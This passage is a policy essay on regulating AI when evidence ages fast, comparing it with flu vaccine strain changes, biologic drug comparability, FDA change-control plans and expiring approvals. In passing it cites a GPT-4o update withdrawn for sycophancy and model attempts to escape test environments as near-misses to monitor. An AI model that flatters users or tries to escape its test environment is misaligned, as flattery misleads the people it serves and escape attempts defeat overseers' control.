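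METR considers even this estimate unreliable. More programmers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI and probably also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent were holding back tasks that they would hate to do by hand. So the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. The method had gone out of date as well as the first result, because it relied on people being willing to work without AI.

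### Orben and Matias on acting with less evidence

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that slow research suits technology companies, with social media and AI as their main examples. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to university scientists, who lack money and access to the companies' data. Good evidence about causes therefore comes late or not at all. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, and companies that don't expect regulation have little reason to pay for research.

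In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben describes further delays. Funders usually wait until the public is already worried about a technology, and researchers then need years to follow enough people to establish cause and effect. TikTok reached 17.7 million monthly users in Britain only two years after launching there.

One proposal is to require only "minimum viable evidence", just enough evidence of a possible harm to start testing ways to prevent it. A panel of experts, affected people or members of the public would set the threshold. The threshold would be lower for a company that obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret. Once the evidence met the threshold, researchers would test remedies while still investigating the harm, without waiting for proof that the product caused it.

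One argument for the lower threshold is that a company's failure to disclose data can be evidence of harm. Suppose one product in five is harmful, and companies withhold their data on 70 per cent of harmful products but only 20 per cent of safe ones. A product whose data is withheld then has a 47 per cent chance of being harmful. If companies instead withhold data on 60 per cent of safe products, perhaps to protect trade secrets or users' privacy, that chance is only 23 per cent, barely above the original 20 per cent. A rule requiring disclosure would make withheld data stronger evidence of harm, because companies with good results would have less reason to withhold them.

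One objection to regulating on weaker evidence is that it leads to worse rules. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that flaws in earlier research led people to misunderstand the harms of social media. They want researchers to fix those flaws before many new studies on children and AI repeat them, and to interpret findings in a measured, incremental way. A government that acted early on a false alarm could restrict something useful without addressing the real cause of the harm.

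Orben and Matias can answer that they would lower the threshold only for testing a remedy, and that the test would show whether the remedy works. They also propose a public "Bad if true" list of suspected harms. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, written with their article in mind, describes how entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in, while scientists kept high standards for questions that need a conclusive answer. Pooling the evidence should also make people less likely to overreact to a single study. Orben seems to keep the two standards separate. In January 2025 she told an audience of worried parents that nobody had the evidence to call social media the main cause of worsening mental health in children.

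This answer is convincing for small, reversible tests. If a chatbot company shows a random half of its consenting users a reminder to take a break, and the reminder has no effect, little is lost. But a national ban on chatbots for teenagers would be a rule even if ministers called it a trial. It would also be hard to learn much from the ban, because there would be no comparison group. The proposal is also less useful for AI-enabled pandemics, because researchers can test a filter against hired attackers but can't see whether it reduces the number of pandemics.

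### Influenza vaccines: changing one part

Other regulators have long dealt with products that change faster than anyone can run trials. Influenza viruses mutate, so each February the World Health Organization recommends which strains to put in the vaccine for the next northern winter. Makers have about six months to produce it. A trial large enough to measure protection would take at least one flu season, by which time the strains might be out of date. The FDA therefore lets makers of licensed vaccines change the strains without a new efficacy trial if they keep the same manufacturing process and the new vaccine passes laboratory tests.

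The assumption is that a new flu strain changes what the vaccine protects against and little else. This has mostly held for safety, with at least one notable failure. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine influenza, and about one in 100,000 developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, because of the vaccine. The assumption is less reliable for effectiveness. American estimates of effectiveness range from 60 per cent in the 2010–11 season to 19 per cent in 2014–15, when the main virus had changed after the experts chose the strains. Health agencies check the old evidence every winter by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, but only after people have had the vaccine.

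A new frontier model doesn't meet the assumption. The developer usually changes the training data and method, and often the model's size, and any of these changes can affect everything the model does. Some smaller updates, such as adding newly discovered attacks to a filter's blocklist, are closer to a strain change. For those, a quick test followed by monitoring may be enough, as long as someone also checks that the filter still blocks the old attacks.

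### Biological drugs: comparing before and after

Makers of biological drugs, which come from living cells, have a similar problem when they move to a bigger factory or change an ingredient. Small differences in how cells grow can alter the drug. Under an international guideline from 2004, the maker compares the structure, purity and potency of the drug from before and after the change. If the two are highly similar, and the maker knows enough to conclude that any remaining differences won't affect patients, it doesn't need new clinical trials.

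Relying on the old evidence here assumes that laboratory measurements capture whatever matters to patients. Sometimes they reveal a difference early enough to act on it. When Genzyme scaled up production of a drug for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, the FDA decided in 2008 that the version from the larger tanks was a different product and needed its own approval.

At other times the measurements miss something. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug, replaced one of its stabilisers. More than 150 patients later developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Scientists have proposed several explanations, including chemicals that leaked from the syringes' rubber stoppers.

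Comparability would suit some changes to AI. If a developer moves a finished model to different chips, it can give both versions the same questions and expect nearly the same answers. After further training, similar test results are much weaker evidence that the two versions are equivalent, because nobody knows which measurements capture everything that matters. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had done well in the company's pre-release tests, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Comparability claims would face the same difficulties as read-across, since both depend on having tested for the right thing.

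### AI medical devices: approving changes in advance

The FDA already regulates some AI that changes after approval. In 2022 Congress let it approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it plans to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without asking the FDA again. For example, the maker of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker would promise to release the update only if the tool still finds at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a set of scans that were not used to train it.

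The plan works if the maker can foresee the changes and has a test that will catch a bad one. The maker of a tool that detects bleeding can meet both conditions, but the developer of a general-purpose model often learns what it can do only after training it. If the developer promised "greater general ability" in its plan, the FDA would have nothing specific to approve.

The testing half of the idea transfers to AI better than the list of changes. Before training, a developer could commit to the tests it will run, the scores that would stop a release, and who will check the results. This would at least make it harder to move the threshold after seeing the scores. For a filter or monitor, which performs a single task, the whole plan could work much as it does for the brain scanner, though the test set would need new attacks as attackers adapt.

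### Evidence that ages more slowly

Some claims about AI don't depend on the latest model. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, separates a model's age from "claim currency", or how far a conclusion still holds after the technology changes. Iacono expects rankings and claims about what AI can't do to go out of date quickly. Findings about how models fail, or about people's trust or working habits, may last longer. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, but it suggests that researchers should update the claims most likely to have changed, since repeating every study after every release would cost too much.

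Giving the same test to several generations of models shows how fast ability is rising and when it might cross a threshold, which a single model's score can't show. SecureBio thinks researchers might be able to repeat a large laboratory trial once a year, and they could use calibrated benchmarks in between. A trend can still mislead when progress is sudden. Extrapolating from scores under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have given little reason to predict a score of 70 per cent by November.

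Evidence about why a failure happens can stay valid longer than a measurement of how often it happens. Bean and colleagues found that language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of medical cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and did worse than people without a chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models also tended to offer a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, and users chose badly between them. The percentages are probably out of date, but patients will still leave out symptoms. Researchers can test whether a newer model asks about missing information without repeating the whole trial.

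Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. A hospital could test a way of working with AI, such as having a nurse check its advice, and switch to better models as they appear. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they added new models during their trial. But the result is then an average over several models, so it can't establish the effect of any one of them.

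Continuous monitoring always includes the current model, and it lets researchers compare results before and after each update, as Parikh and colleagues propose. How quickly it can detect a problem depends on how common the harm is. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that reports have doubled, an agency must monitor for as long as it would normally take to receive about 13 reports. That is less than a day if it normally receives 100 reports a week. If it receives two a month, it needs more than six months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. For a harm that has never happened, the agency could count only near-misses, such as a model's attempts to escape from a test environment.

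The European Union grants some drugs a conditional approval that lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it while it finishes its studies. An AI law could likewise let a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability expire after, say, six months, or sooner if someone published a much better way of using the model. The developer would then have to supply fresh evidence to keep the model on sale, without the regulator first having to prove that the old evidence was no longer valid. Restrictions could expire too, since withholding a model achieves less once freely available rivals can do the same things.

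An expiry date works only if the regulator can finish its review on time. The EU's approval of glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but EU scientists hadn't finished their assessment, so the European Commission extended the approval for a year. The chemical didn't change during that year, but an AI agency that fell a year behind would be renewing approvals using evidence that predates several new generations of models and of the tools people use with them.
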